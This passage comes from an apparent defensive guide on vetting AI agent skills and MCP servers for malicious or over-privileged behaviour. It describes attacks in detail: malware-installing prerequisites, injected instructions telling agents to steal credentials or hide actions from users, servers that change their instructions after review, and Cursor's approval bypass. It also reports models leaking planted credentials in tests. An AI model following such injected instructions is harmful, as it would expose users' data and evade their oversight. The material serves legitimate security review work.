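| Two TradingView assistants | A prerequisite that sent the agent to a text-sharing site for a command | "Pass" for one, no verdict for the other | What the command downloaded |
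| omnicogg | A command at the top of the README, in a text file of 22 MB | VirusTotal found it clean; Unit 42's text has ClawScan still reviewing it, but its screenshot shows "Pass" | What the command installed |
| money-radar | Instructions to fetch a product list from an outside site and always use its referral links | It passed detection tools | The site's history, and which products the publisher would promote next |
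| letssendit | Instructions for agents to pay cryptocurrency into the operator's wallet | It passed detection tools | How the operator profited from later buyers |

In every row, someone who opened the instruction file or README could have found a reason to stop without knowing what the malware was. Part of the money-radar file was in Chinese, so some reviewers would have needed a translation. The money-radar and letssendit skills installed no malware, so a reviewer checking only for malicious code might have let them through. To catch them, she would have had to ask whose interests each skill served.

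Some of the skills in Koi's audit were much harder to catch. Two prediction-market tools had working search code with a backdoor at about line 180. A weather skill read the agent's credentials file and sent it to an outside address. The permissions these skills needed for their stated purposes, such as internet access, looked ordinary. Liu and colleagues found a skill called "email" that secretly copied every message to an attacker. A manifest that declared "send email" would have been accurate for it. A reviewer would have to inspect the files to catch skills like these.

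The marketplace labels are easy to misread. In the 31 May snapshot that Koc and colleagues used, ClawHub rated 37.8 per cent of skills suspicious, which means that users should review a skill before trusting it, not that its developer is accused of wrongdoing. It rated 61.9 per cent clean, but 32.7 per cent of those still carried a SkillSpector advisory. An AI model gave nearly all of the verdicts, so a passing verdict doesn't mean that a person has read the skill. *After the Party* (2026) likewise warns that a registry's status fields are weaker evidence than a documented review.

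### Why the counts of malicious skills differ

Published counts of malicious skills range from dozens to more than a thousand, mostly because teams counted different things at different times. At the low end, *ClawdPwned*, which audited ClawHub against a standard list of AI security risks, identified 49 skills as likely malicious.

| Source | Malicious | Examined | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 341 | 2,857 on ClawHub | A researcher validated each finding |
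| Koi, 16 February | 824 | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | The same audit, continued as the registry grew |
| Antiy CERT, 5 February | 1,184 | ClawHub's historical repository | Packages, including those already removed |
| Snyk, 5 February | 76 | 3,984 on ClawHub and Skills.sh | Researchers confirmed each by hand |
| *ClawdPwned* | 49 | 2,556 on ClawHub | Judged likely malicious |
| Liu and colleagues, January | 157 | 98,380 on two other registries | Misbehaved when run, and two reviewers agreed |
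| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 206 | 67,453 on ClawHub | Automated verdicts on the latest versions |

Copies inflate the larger counts. Two accounts published 1,067 of the 1,184 packages Antiy CERT counted, and Snyk also counts a skill again when someone republishes it under a new name. Liu and colleagues call their count of 157 a lower bound because many suspicious skills contained code that never ran during the test.

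The gap between Koi's and Snyk's figures may exist because Snyk confirmed fewer suspicious skills by hand. Both examined ClawHub in the same week, and Snyk's suspicious-download detector fired on 10.9 per cent of it, close to the 12 per cent that Koi called malicious. The figure in *ClawdPwned* is harder to explain, unless the audit took place after ClawHub had started removing skills.

Some sources mistakenly give a much larger malicious rate of 36.8 per cent. This is the share of skills, 1,467 in all, in which Snyk found at least one security flaw of any kind. Snyk called them "malicious payloads" in its headline, though many had faults such as a password left in the text by a careless developer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, repeats 36.8 per cent as the malicious rate. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that two scanners flagged 36 and 42 per cent of the ClawHub skills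 they checked, but a flagged skill still needs to be examined and may not be malicious.

For someone about to install a skill, the proportion of skills that are malicious matters more than the total number. Koi's first audit put it at about 12 per cent, and ClawHub's own verdicts put it at 0.3 per cent at the end of May. The later figure is probably too low, because it relies on the kind of screening that missed Unit 42's five skills.

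### How reliably people catch the signs

All of this analysis benefits from hindsight. A prerequisite that installs malware is obvious once Koi has explained it, but a reviewer sees it among many legitimate prerequisites and doesn't know that anything is wrong.

Song and colleagues come closest to measuring how well people do. They built a mock marketplace of 13 MCP servers, four of them malicious, and asked 20 people to choose servers for a travel-planning agent. Fifteen (75 per cent) chose at least one malicious server. Participants picked about three servers on average, and a random choice of three would include a malicious one 71 per cent of the time, so the participants did no better than chance.

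The researchers then told participants that four of the servers were malicious and asked which ones. One participant found all four, and eight found none. In total, the 20 participants made 23 of 80 possible correct identifications, or 29 per cent. The six people with a security role made 13 of a possible 24, while the other 14 made 10 of a possible 56.

This study is small, and it may underestimate a reviewer's chance of catching ClawHavoc. Song and colleagues designed their malicious servers to look legitimate, and one represented an attack in which the server turns harmful only later. A crude set-up step could be easier to spot. But the participants could also read the source code, which a reviewer who sees only a listing cannot.

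Measurements of automated checks are easier to find. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), an automated check of each skill's full content caught 81 of 131 confirmed malicious skills, or 62 per cent, and the researchers' own method caught 109, or 83 per cent. Both rates overstate detection, because the 131 include only skills that at least one of the two methods found. VirusTotal, which relies more on known signatures, caught 21.6 per cent of the malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* (2026). *MalSkillBench* attributes this to the harmful step often reading like a plausible prerequisite.

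"Reliably" can therefore only mean that a reviewer who reads the whole text and knows what to look for can find the signs. None of these studies measures how often people catch a ClawHavoc-style prerequisite before installing. To measure this, an employer could add a few harmless dummy skills with suspicious-looking set-up steps to the review queue and count how many get through.

### Choosing a decision

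A reviewer needs more options than approving or rejecting a plugin. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) treats a developer's intent and a skill's exposure as separate things to measure, and the two call for different responses. If the intent looks bad, the reviewer should refuse the plugin. If a plugin from an honest developer could do too much damage, she may be able to limit it.

*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) treats the review as a decision about what to authorise, and one of the review questions is which actions the agent can take without asking the user. One example skill tells the agent to append reminders to SKILL.md for future sessions. The reminders aren't malicious, but approving the skill would authorise the agent to change its own instructions after the review.

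| Decision | When it fits | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The purpose explains all the access, the reviewer can see what will run, its version is fixed, and the session has no complete route for data to leave | Enables it and records the version |
| Approve with narrower access | The purpose makes sense, but the component would get more access than it needs, and the platform can enforce a limit | Sets the limit before enabling it |
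| Send for inspection | Something important is out of sight, such as code fetched at start-up or a script nobody has read | Keeps it disabled and passes on specific questions |
| Refuse | The set-up requires an unknown program or an unreadable command, the name imitates another product, or the instructions tell the agent to hide something from the user | Keeps it disabled and reports it to the marketplace |

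Where more than one row fits, the lower one applies. The second row depends on the platform enforcing permission limits. *SkillGuard* (2026), a research framework, lets each permission be set to allow, confirm or deny, with limits such as access to the workspace only. Skills in its reference set needed 7.4 permissions on average, so narrowing access by hand would be tedious. On a platform that does not enforce such limits, the reviewer has to use a sandbox or a separate account, or choose another row.

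Invoice-match 1.2.0 goes to inspection. Its purpose is reasonable, and reading invoices and sending email both fit that purpose. Neither the manifest nor the SKILL.md header contains instructions to install a helper program. But the mail server comes from an unpinned package whose code the reviewer hasn't seen, and nobody has read the Python script.

The plugin also has everything needed to leak data. The invoices are private, the outside suppliers who send them could put instructions in them, and the mail server can send messages out. Pre-approving every Python command exposes more data and adds more ways to send it out, because a Python command can open the payroll folder or contact a website without a prompt.

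The accountant should not enable the plugin just to see how it behaves, because the mail server would start at once. She should send the inspector the seven questions that the manifest left open. If the answers are good, the developer pins the package, and the pre-approval is limited to the one script, the plugin could move up to approval with narrower access. She would then run it in a sandbox that contains the invoices folder but no payroll files or storage token, and that can connect only to the company's mail service. If the server copies messages to an address the developer never mentioned, she should refuse the plugin.

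## Checking the declaration against the component's files

The inspector who takes over invoice-match has the plugin's files and the seven questions the manifest left open. Her job is to list what the developer declares, list what the files can do, and compare the two lists.

Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, define the comparison using two sets, D for declared capabilities and A for actual ones. A capability in A but not in D is under-declared, and one in D but not in A is over-declared. A component can have both faults at once. *SkillProbe* (2026) records each capability as a resource plus a level of access, so reading the invoices folder and writing to it are separate entries. The inspector can get most of D from the manifest in a few minutes and spends nearly all her time working out A.

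### The check in order

She starts by listing every file in the bundle, including files that nothing else mentions. *Beyond Maliciousness* describes a family of skills with a set-up script that makes lasting changes to the agent's configuration, although no skill file mentions the script. An agent testing such a skill would never run the script, so the inspector has to find it in the folder. She also notes anything she cannot read, such as a compiled program. If the component resembles a well-known one, she compares the two line by line. Liu and colleagues found a copy of a legitimate presentation skill in which three added lines, in a file of 487, made the agent upload the user's files.

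Invoice-match contains only its manifest, SKILL.md, a README and a script called `match.py`. The marketplace entry adds nothing to these files, so there are no hidden hooks or monitors.

Next she infers capabilities from the text and code, noting the resource, the access and the line number wherever a line touches a file, a command, a credential or the network. Instructions count as much as code, because a sentence telling the agent to upload a report gives the skill network access even if no script uses the network. In the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious, 84.2 per cent of the faults were in SKILL.md and 8.5 per cent in scripts. She then follows the data from where the component reads it to where it ends up.

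In `match.py` she finds that the script reads the token for the company's file storage from an environment variable and contacts an outside host, neither of which is in the manifest. According to the code, the script uses the token to fetch purchase orders to compare with the invoices, and it gets exchange rates from the host when an invoice is in a foreign currency.

The third step is to find the component's dependencies, which are the packages, repositories and accounts it relies on, and check who publishes each one and whether its version is fixed. Of the 2,871 skills with dependencies in *Beyond Maliciousness*, 2,830 had at least one dependency without a fixed version, and 75 relied on a host that an outsider might be able to take over. Confirming that a package exists is not enough, because it may be a lookalike that an attacker registered.

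The inspector downloads the current release of the mail package without installing it and finds that the agent fills in the recipient's address, so the accounts team's address in the manifest is only a default. The server can also attach files, and it uses the email account already set up on the accountant's machine. These findings apply only to that release.

She now runs the plugin for the first time, in a sandbox with sample invoices and fake credentials. If a fake token appears in the outgoing traffic, the plugin sent it. Before this run, she gives the agent the same task without the plugin, because agents run commands and read settings on their own. *Beyond Maliciousness* included such a control run for a small group of skills, and the agent used the shell and read environment variables in every one.

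Her first run uses invoices in pounds, and the script makes no outside connections. When she adds an invoice in euros, the script connects to the exchange-rate host and sends a currency and a date, but not the token. After each run she compares the agent's configuration and memory files with earlier copies. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that a skill that changes those files can affect later sessions that don't use the skill.

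The last step is to put the results beside the manifest.

| Capability | Manifest | Files | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoices folder | Declared | `match.py` opens it | Seen in both runs |
| Email the accounts team | Declared | Default address of the mail server | Seen in both runs |
| Email other people | "Send email" sets no limit | The server accepts any address | Worked when the inspector tried it |
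| Read the file-storage token | Not declared | `match.py` reads it | Seen in both runs |
| Contact an exchange-rate host | Not declared | `match.py`, for foreign invoices | Seen in the second run only |
| Open other folders | Not declared | Not in `match.py`, but the pre-approval covers any Python command | Not seen |

*SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts mismatches into three groups: conflicts, declared behaviour that the component doesn't implement, and behaviour that it doesn't declare. Where the evidence is incomplete, it records the result as unknown. An inspector should do the same, as in the last row of this table, because an empty cell in the sandbox column is easy to mistake for proof that the plugin never does something.

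Nothing here suggests that the developer of invoice-match meant harm. The accountant had planned to give the plugin no storage token and to let it connect only to the mail service, which would stop it from fetching purchase orders or exchange rates. She can do without those functions, or she can ask for a token that reads only purchase orders and allow one more host. Without the inspection, she would have discovered the problem when the plugin failed, and might have fixed it by removing the limits. The developer still has to explain why the skill needs approval for every Python command, since the reason isn't in any of the files.

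### How often declarations match

Invoice-match is an invented example, but its faults are common. *Beyond Maliciousness*, published in October 2026, compares the declarations of 6,309 skills with their files. Of these skills, 3,947 came from skillsmp, an index of skills hosted on GitHub, and 2,362 came from ClawHub. The sample excludes the most popular skills, which other people already examine, and those that hardly anyone installs.

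Between 28 July and 25 August, an AI model read every file in each bundle, helped by four fixed checks for warning signs such as passwords in the code and invisible characters. An AI agent then used all but three of the skills in a sandbox, and in most cases a model from a different company judged the record of what happened.

The researchers' software found a readable header in 6,061 of the 6,309 skills. Of those, 770 listed tools under `allowed-tools`, the field that lets tools run without a permission prompt. The researchers compared these lists with what the files could do.

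| Tool list compared with the files | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 166 | 22% |
| Understated only | 300 | 39% |
| Overstated only | 147 | 19% |
| Understated one capability and overstated another | 157 | 20% |

In total, 457 lists (59 per cent) left out something the bundle does. Developers most often omitted shell commands and network access. When they listed something the bundle doesn't do, it was most often reading files. The comparison doesn't cover credentials, because the header has no field for them that software can check.

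The 59 per cent doesn't mean that most of these developers misled anyone. A developer may have a good reason to leave the shell off the list, such as wanting the user to approve each command. The 304 skills that overstated something are arguably worse for the user, because they switch off prompts for tools they don't need. The overall rate depends heavily on where the skills come from. On ClawHub, 88 per cent of the lists understated the bundle, compared with 31 per cent on skillsmp.

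All these figures warrant some care. Metano Labs, which employs three of the five researchers, builds and operates the scanner. No outsider has evaluated it, and the company keeps its scoring rules and raw results private. The scanner's verdicts also vary between scans. In 89 repeat scans, it gave the same verdict 84 per cent of the time. Most of the changes involved skills close to the threshold for a threat, though two went from benign to flagged.

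Other teams have found mismatches with different methods. Wu and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks also counted a skill's written description as part of its declaration. Of the 49,943 skills they took from ClawHub, 80.0 per cent had at least one mismatch. By their count, undeclared capabilities made up a slight majority of the mismatches (135,187 of 250,706, or 54 per cent).

Meng and colleagues had people review ClawHub's 500 most downloaded skills and 133 packages from a collection of test attacks. The reviewers found 319 of the 633 to be inconsistent. Even if that includes all 133 test packages, at least 186 of the popular skills were inconsistent. The researchers' software found 89 per cent of the inconsistent skills, and 87 per cent of the skills it flagged were inconsistent. But it located only 58 per cent of the individual inconsistencies, so an inspector could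 use a tool like this to decide which skills to read closely, but not as a substitute for reading them.

MCP servers have the same problem. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) reports that 9.93 per cent of tools had descriptions that did not match their code. These tools appeared in 775 of the 2,214 servers, or 35 per cent.

### Why developers declare too little

Earlier studies of Android apps, browser extensions and Alexa skills found the opposite fault. Developers there usually asked for more access than they needed.

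*Beyond Maliciousness* attributes the difference to enforcement. An Android developer who forgets to request a permission finds out when the app fails, and adds the request. If she requests access that the app never uses, nothing breaks, so unneeded requests stay and accumulate.

In a skill, nothing breaks in either case. The developer of invoice-match could leave the storage token out of the manifest because the script reads it anyway. She may have added the exchange rates months after writing the declaration, and she would have seen no error if she didn't update it. This can happen even if agent developers are as honest as Android developers.

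This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it by enforcing declarations on one platform and observing how developers respond. It also suggests that a longer form would not help much on its own. A new field for credentials would let honest developers declare them, but a token they forgot to declare would still work.

### Bad intent and excessive access

A mismatch is weak evidence of malice, because honest developers often leave things out. Wu and colleagues attribute 81.1 per cent of the mismatches they classified to oversight and 18.9 per cent to bad intent. Liu and colleagues found behaviour that a reader could not have inferred from the documentation in 115 of their 157 malicious skills, and argue that honest developers have no reason to hide functions. Their argument holds for deliberate hiding but not for accidental omissions.

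Some undeclared behaviours are more likely to be adversarial than others. Wu's team classified about 10 per cent of undeclared file access as adversarial, compared with 37 per cent of undeclared network access and 56 per cent of undeclared credential use. Rules and an AI model assigned these labels, and the team's human check did not cover them, so the ranking is more credible than the exact percentages. The ranking suggests that the inspector should ask about the storage token in invoice-match before asking about the exchange rates.

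In *Beyond Maliciousness*, the threat verdict measures signs that a skill is trying to do harm. Exposure measures how much damage the skill's access could allow, whatever its developer intended.

| Threat verdict | Low exposure | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 3,658 | 1,007 | 745 | 561 |
| Suspicious | 0 | 23 | 75 | 34 |
| Malicious | 0 | 0 | 52 | 154 |

The last two columns total 1,306 benign skills and 315 flagged ones with high or critical exposure. A review that checked only for malice would have passed four in five of the skills that could do the most damage.

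Some of those 1,306 could be malicious skills that the scanner missed. To check, the researchers picked 140 skills at random from all those judged benign and read every file. They found no missed threats, which makes a miss rate above about 2.1 per cent unlikely. Even at that rate, only about 125 of the 5,971 benign verdicts would be wrong. The flagged skills were checked less, because human review of them was unfinished at publication. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were offensive security tools, which a company's own security testers might want.

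The researchers also counted 397 skills that combined credential access with network access, and 628 that had a complete route for data to leave. They saw no data leak along these routes. Invoice-match would belong to both groups, although neither the token nor the outside host appears in its manifest.

Two skills on ClawHub illustrate the distinction. One openly states that it uses the user's existing login to copy meeting notes to her machine. According to Koc and colleagues, it got the highest possible risk score from NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner and a clean verdict from ClawHub, and both were right. The other controls Roku streaming devices and comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer. ClawHub rated it suspicious because it can also take commands through Telegram, which its documentation doesn't properly disclose. A reviewer might accept the meeting-notes skill as it is and ask the Roku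 developer to document or remove the Telegram route.

Whether access is excessive also depends on the task. *SkillScope* (2026) argues that the same action by the same skill can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. For example, invoice-match has to send an email if the accountant asks it to report discrepancies, but not if she only asks it to add up the month's invoices. The reviewer cannot know at install time which she will ask for, so has to allow for both.

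Skills written in good faith can also have weaknesses that outsiders exploit. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) scanned 1,587 skills from 75 popular GitHub repositories, and three analysts confirmed 53 of the scanner's 59 findings. In some cases, text that the agent fetched from elsewhere could control which commands it ran. The paper also tested changes for 55 findings, including two that involved several skills. In 47 cases, the change blocked the test attack without breaking the skill's legitimate work.

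### Reading the files and running them

*Beyond Maliciousness* flagged 303 skills as threats by reading their files and 44 by running the skills. Only 11 of the 336 flagged skills were on both lists.

Part of the gap arises because a single run shows only some of what a skill can do. Half of the skills could run shell commands, but only about one in twelve did so in the sandbox. The sandbox judge also reported just three kinds of threat, and the researchers already knew that two of them produced false alarms. The 33 skills that only the sandbox flagged are therefore leads, and some may be false alarms.

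The two methods agreed more often about exposure, but both flagged only 978 of 3,339 skills. Reading the files found unvetted third-party components in 703 skills, while sandbox testing found them in one, because a missing version number is visible in a file but usually has no effect on the day of the test. Sandbox testing more often showed harm spreading beyond the component itself.

Liu and colleagues saved computation by searching 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and running only the 4,287 that matched. Each skill ran in its own container, with fake keys and a 60-second limit, while software recorded its files, system calls and network traffic. The team triggered each skill with its documented commands and with inputs written by an AI model, and repeated each test three to five times.

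Of the 4,287 skills, 762 triggered a sandbox alarm, and the reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious. About four in five alarms did not lead to a confirmed case, and most of those came from legitimate tools whose normal behavior looks suspicious, such as password managers and penetration-testing kits. A person therefore needs to interpret a sandbox alarm, just as they would a suspicious line of code.

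The team also went back to 413 of the candidates it had not confirmed, and classed 1.9 per cent of them as attacks that the test had missed because they needed more than one session. If the sample is typical, there would be about 80 such attacks among the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. Another 93.2 per cent of the sample contained triggers that had not fired within 60 seconds. The test therefore left most of the candidates unresolved. This doesn't show that thousands more skills were malicious, because code that didn't run may be harmless. The other 94,093 skills never ran.

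For a single plugin, the inspector can both read the code and run it, using what she reads to decide what to test. With invoice-match, she tried a euro invoice because she had seen the exchange-rate code.

### Why scanners disagree

An inspector with many components to check will rely partly on scanners. Koc and colleagues, of the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared three scanners on the latest versions of 67,453 ClawHub skills. VirusTotal mainly checks the files for known malware, a rule-based scanner checks code and text for dangerous patterns, and SkillSpector assesses the instructions and declared capabilities.

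Between them, the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills. Of those, 81.9 per cent were flagged by only one scanner, and 468, or 0.69 per cent of all the skills, were flagged by all three.

The scanners do disagree, but the 81.9 per cent figure makes the disagreement look more evenly spread among them than it was. SkillSpector flagged nearly half of all skills, while the other two flagged fewer than 8 per cent each, so most of SkillSpector's flags could not have had a match. It accounts for 91 per cent of the skills that only one scanner flagged. It also flagged 79 per cent of the skills that the rule-based scanner flagged, which looks like agreement. VirusTotal and the rule-based scanner make a fairer comparison because they flag at similar rates. Of the 9,073 skills that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 586.

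The scanners differ mostly because they look for different problems. Among the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 72.8 per cent and SkillSpector 6.8 per cent. Among those it judged suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75.3 per cent and VirusTotal 12.7 per cent. In about a quarter of the malicious cases, no scanner flagged the skill, and ClawHub relied on other evidence, such as where the skill came from. Because ClawHub's verdicts are also automated, readers can't tell from these figures which scanner is right.

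In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested a static scanner on malicious skills they had created. It caught 26 of 28 that stole data, 5 of 12 that relied on plain-language manipulation, and none of the 11 that damaged the user's files with ordinary commands. The groups are small, but the result is a reason to read every command that deletes or overwrites something, even when the scanner finds nothing.

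*Context Matters* treats scanner results as alerts because no reliable set of correct answers exists to test them against. An inspector can do the same, using alerts to decide where to look first. A clean result from one scanner covers only what that scanner examines, so a malicious component can still pass. *MalSkills* (2026), for example, reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already had security checks.

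### What inspection cannot settle

A test can miss behaviour that occurs only under certain conditions, such as on a particular date, on a particular company's network or after several sessions. If the condition is in readable code, the inspector can find it and test what happens when it is met, as she did with the euro invoice. If it depends on a reply from an outside server, she can see the request in the code but can't know what the server will send back next month. Longer tests with more varied inputs help, but she can't try every input.

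Plain-language instructions are harder to check against the declaration because their effect depends on the model that reads them. An instruction in SKILL.md may lead one model to send a file, while another refuses or ignores the instruction.

Chen and colleagues ran malicious skills with two models in a sandbox containing a planted credential. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked it in 1 of 150 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12 of 236, but these results do not rank the two models, because they were not tested on the same set of skills. In a rough comparison on the seven types of attack that both faced, Claude recognised the threat in about 69 per cent of cases and Gemini in about 30 per cent.

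A sandbox run with no harmful behaviour can therefore mean that the skill is harmless or that this model didn't follow the skill's malicious instructions. For skills that contain injected instructions, *MalSkillBench* separates runs in which the agent behaved as the attacker intended, noticed the instruction and refused, or behaved normally. It counts a refusal as evidence against the skill, and an inspector should too, since the next user's model may not refuse. She should also test with the model and platform that the accountant uses, and record both, because the result may not hold for others.

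Checking each component against its declaration can still miss harm caused by components interacting. Gandhi and colleagues give the example of a backup skill that saves the user's private keys in a shared folder, and a debugging skill that uploads recent files from that folder to a public site. If a malicious web page persuades the agent to use one after the other, the keys become public. An accurate manifest for each skill would not prevent this, because neither manifest controls what the agent does with the other skill's files.

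Such cases seem to be rare, or at least rarely found. The team's scanner identified two cases among the 1,587 public skills. In one, a skill that retrieves past conversations could pass them to a skill that posts to Slack. In the other, a feed monitor and a tool for diagnosing login problems could together disclose a token. The scanner found 99.6 per cent of the risky combinations in a benchmark, but the benchmark was built around such combinations, so we can't infer much from that result about how many the scanner missed among the public skills.

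An inspector who checks one component at a time can't find these combinations. The inspector of invoice-match doesn't know what else the accountant has installed, but she can ask for a list and look for plugins that share a folder, credential or outbound channel with invoice-match. For example, a plugin that saves email attachments into the invoices folder would let anyone who can email the company feed text to an agent that holds the storage token and can send mail. She needs to repeat this check whenever the accountant adds another plugin, even if invoice-match hasn't changed.

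## Tying approval to one version and reviewing changes

The inspector's findings on invoice-match cover only the copy she checked, but the accountant may use the plugin for months. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. Anything that changes during that gap will run under an approval meant for the earlier version.

*Loop Engineering* (2026), a paper on coding agents in production, closes the gap by defining each approval as a receipt that records who gave it and when, the action, the target, the version, the scope, and whether anyone has used it. The receipt is valid only while its version matches the current one, so the approval lapses if the code changes, even if every name stays the same. An install approval that worked this way would cover one exact copy of invoice-match, and a changed copy would need a new approval.

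### What can change after approval

The component can change through an ordinary release or because someone has taken over the developer's account. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that a hijacked repository delivers malicious code as a routine update to people who already trust it, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to install anything. *Context Matters* found 121 skills that forwarded to seven repositories vulnerable to this kind of takeover, which can happen when an owner renames a GitHub account and leaves the old name available for someone else to register.

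A dependency can change while the component stays the same. *Deadbugz*, a Pillar Security disclosure (Fogel, 2026), describes a counterfeit email package called postmark-mcp that gained users in 2025 before an update made it secretly copy outgoing email. A reviewer who read an early release would have found a working email tool. The unpinned mail package in invoice-match could change in the same way.

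The configuration can change too, including the command that starts an MCP server. A web page that a skill tells the agent to read can also change. An MCP server sends its tool descriptions again each time the application connects, and can announce a new list mid-session. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, also lists gradual drift, in which small changes, each harmless by itself, turn a good tool into a bad one.

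Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry. Just over half (51.1 per cent) had changed their description, packages or remote address between versions. In 370 cases (4.2 per cent), the server had moved to a different host under the same registry name. Many of the developers may simply have changed hosting company, but existing users get no notice of the move through the protocol. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so these figures exclude changes to the tools themselves.

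### The Cursor case

MITRE's public vulnerability record *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) describes CVE-2025-54136, a flaw in Cursor, a code editor built for programming with AI. According to the record, once a user of version 1.2.4 or earlier had accepted an MCP server, someone else could replace the command in its configuration and Cursor would run the new command without asking again. Cursor evidently tied the approval to the configuration entry, whatever command it contained.

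The flaw's severity score in the record is 7.2 out of 10, which counts as high. An attacker needed write access to a shared repository or to the user's machine. Most strangers would lack that access, but someone who had compromised a colleague's account could have it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation in its assessment dated 4 August 2025.

*ETDI* (2025) had described the general weakness two months earlier. MCP clients, the applications that connect an agent to servers, often approve a tool by name or for one session and don't check its full definition again, so a changed definition doesn't trigger a new approval request. The remedy is to store the content the user accepted, compare it with the current content, and ask again if they differ. Cursor fixed its flaw in version 1.3.

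That fix covers the configuration file, but the tools that a server offers need their own check. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, examined eight MCP clients and scanners for such a check. They found none that asked for a new approval when a tool began to accept more kinds of input, though they could not tell for two of the products. Visual Studio Code, for example, stores an approval under the tool's identifier. The only check they found for changed tools is in a development kit from Vercel, and it works only if a developer switches it on.

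Version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's machine, added a `shell` argument to one of its tools, which let the agent choose the command interpreter. Every old request still worked, so nothing appeared to have broken, but a safety rule written for one interpreter no longer covered everything the tool could run.

### Two changes after review in 2026

In June 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported a demonstration by AIR, a security company. AIR published a web-page-building skill that sent the agent to an outside page for set-up instructions. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced that page with one that made agents run a script, which only sent the user's email address to AIR. The skill's own files hadn't changed, so a check of them would still have passed.

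One marketplace's public scan record, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), rated the skill safe on 23 April and described the outside page as "a standard setup procedure" on the vendor's own domain. But the domain belonged to AIR, while the Google design tool that the skill supposedly used has a Google address. A reviewer who compared the two addresses could have stopped the skill before the page changed.

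AIR claims that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The Hacker News notes that nobody has independently confirmed this and that AIR was launching its own skill marketplace. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, also attributes the number to the company. Sequoia Capital, an investor in AIR, repeats it without that caution in *Partnering with Air*. AIR is therefore the only source for the scale, although anyone can see that a linked page can change after a review.

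Fogel's own case, disclosed on 12 August 2026, involved a server that offered to format and summarise text. After several ordinary calls, the server began sending the agent different instructions, to look for credentials and hide this from the user. Pillar reports that its researchers saw the change when they sent harmless requests to the live server, and found the same logic in its public source code.

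Pinning the code would have preserved the harmful instructions, which were already in it. A short trial would have missed them. Someone who read the source could have found them, and a client that compared the current tool descriptions with the approved ones would have detected the change. Fogel recommends that clients make this comparison and request renewed approval.

Pillar's evidence for what it calls an active campaign shows only attempts. One account had opened 23 pull requests to add the server to other projects, and GitHub showed none as merged when Pillar checked. Pillar interprets the delay as a way to evade researchers. This is not confirmed, though it is hard to think of an innocent reason for the delay.

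### What a hash covers

A content hash is a short value that software computes from the bytes of a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different value. If a reviewer saves the hash of what she read, software can later check that the file is still the same. The hash does not show that the file is safe, and it covers only the bytes it was computed from. A hash of `SKILL.md` does not cover `match.py`, and a hash of the whole plugin folder does not cover a package downloaded at start-up.

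Claude Code, for example, offers several ways to pin a plugin. According to Anthropic, a marketplace entry can name an exact git commit, and Claude Code installs that commit even if the branch or tag listed with it now points to a different one. An entry for a zip archive can include a SHA-256 hash, and Claude Code won't install any download that doesn't match it.

A version number is much weaker, because the developer types it in. Existing users get an update only when the number changes, but two colleagues who install "1.2.0" in different weeks could receive different files. An entry for an npm package may give a range, such as `^2.0.0`, which accepts later releases. If a marketplace produces the plugin by running a command on the user's machine, Claude Code runs that command again each session, and the version number doesn't determine what it produces.

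The marketplace's owner controls the pin by writing the commit or hash into the catalogue. Claude Code can tie the catalogue itself to a branch or tag but not to an exact commit, so a pin in a stranger's catalogue protects the user from the plugin's developer but not from the stranger. A company that keeps its own catalogue avoids this risk.

| Remedy | What it keeps the same | What can still change |
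|---|---|---|
| Content hash of the bundle | Every file that went into the hash | Anything the component downloads or connects to |
| Pinned commit | The component's files in its repository | Packages and web pages that those files refer to |
| Pinned dependencies | The exact release of each package, if the pins include the packages it relies on in turn | Remote services that the packages call |
| Local copy of remote text | The instructions the agent reads, if the skill points to the copy | The original page, so the copy may become outdated |
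| Automatic updates switched off | The installed copy | Unpinned packages fetched at start-up, and remote services |
| Renewed approval when access grows | The access the user agreed to | How the component uses that access |

The last row would not have helped the users of postmark-mcp, because the package could already send email and needed no new access to copy messages to another address.

A reviewer can't hash the program behind a remote service because she never has a copy of it. She can hash the names, descriptions and inputs of the tools the service offers, which would have caught the change in Fogel's case. But the service can start doing something different with the invoices it receives without changing any of those. In tests by Ameur and colleagues, this kind of change got past every rule they tried, including one that pinned the tool's definition.

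A remote service's answers can change even when its operator is honest. *ProbeID* (2026) describes tests that sent the same requests to 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools gave different answers from day 22 on, although every recorded server version stayed the same. At least one of those tools reported current conditions, so its answers were supposed to change.

*ProbeID* also describes a check that compares a tool's answers with earlier ones. When the researchers swapped tools during 16 benchmark tasks, the check reduced corrupted calls from 6.3 to 1.7 per cent. But it refused only three of seven changed tools. Three of the four it accepted had one recorded request to compare, which is too few for the check ever to raise an alarm. For a remote service, then, the reviewer is mostly deciding whether to trust the operator and how much data to share with them.

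### The cost of holding versions still

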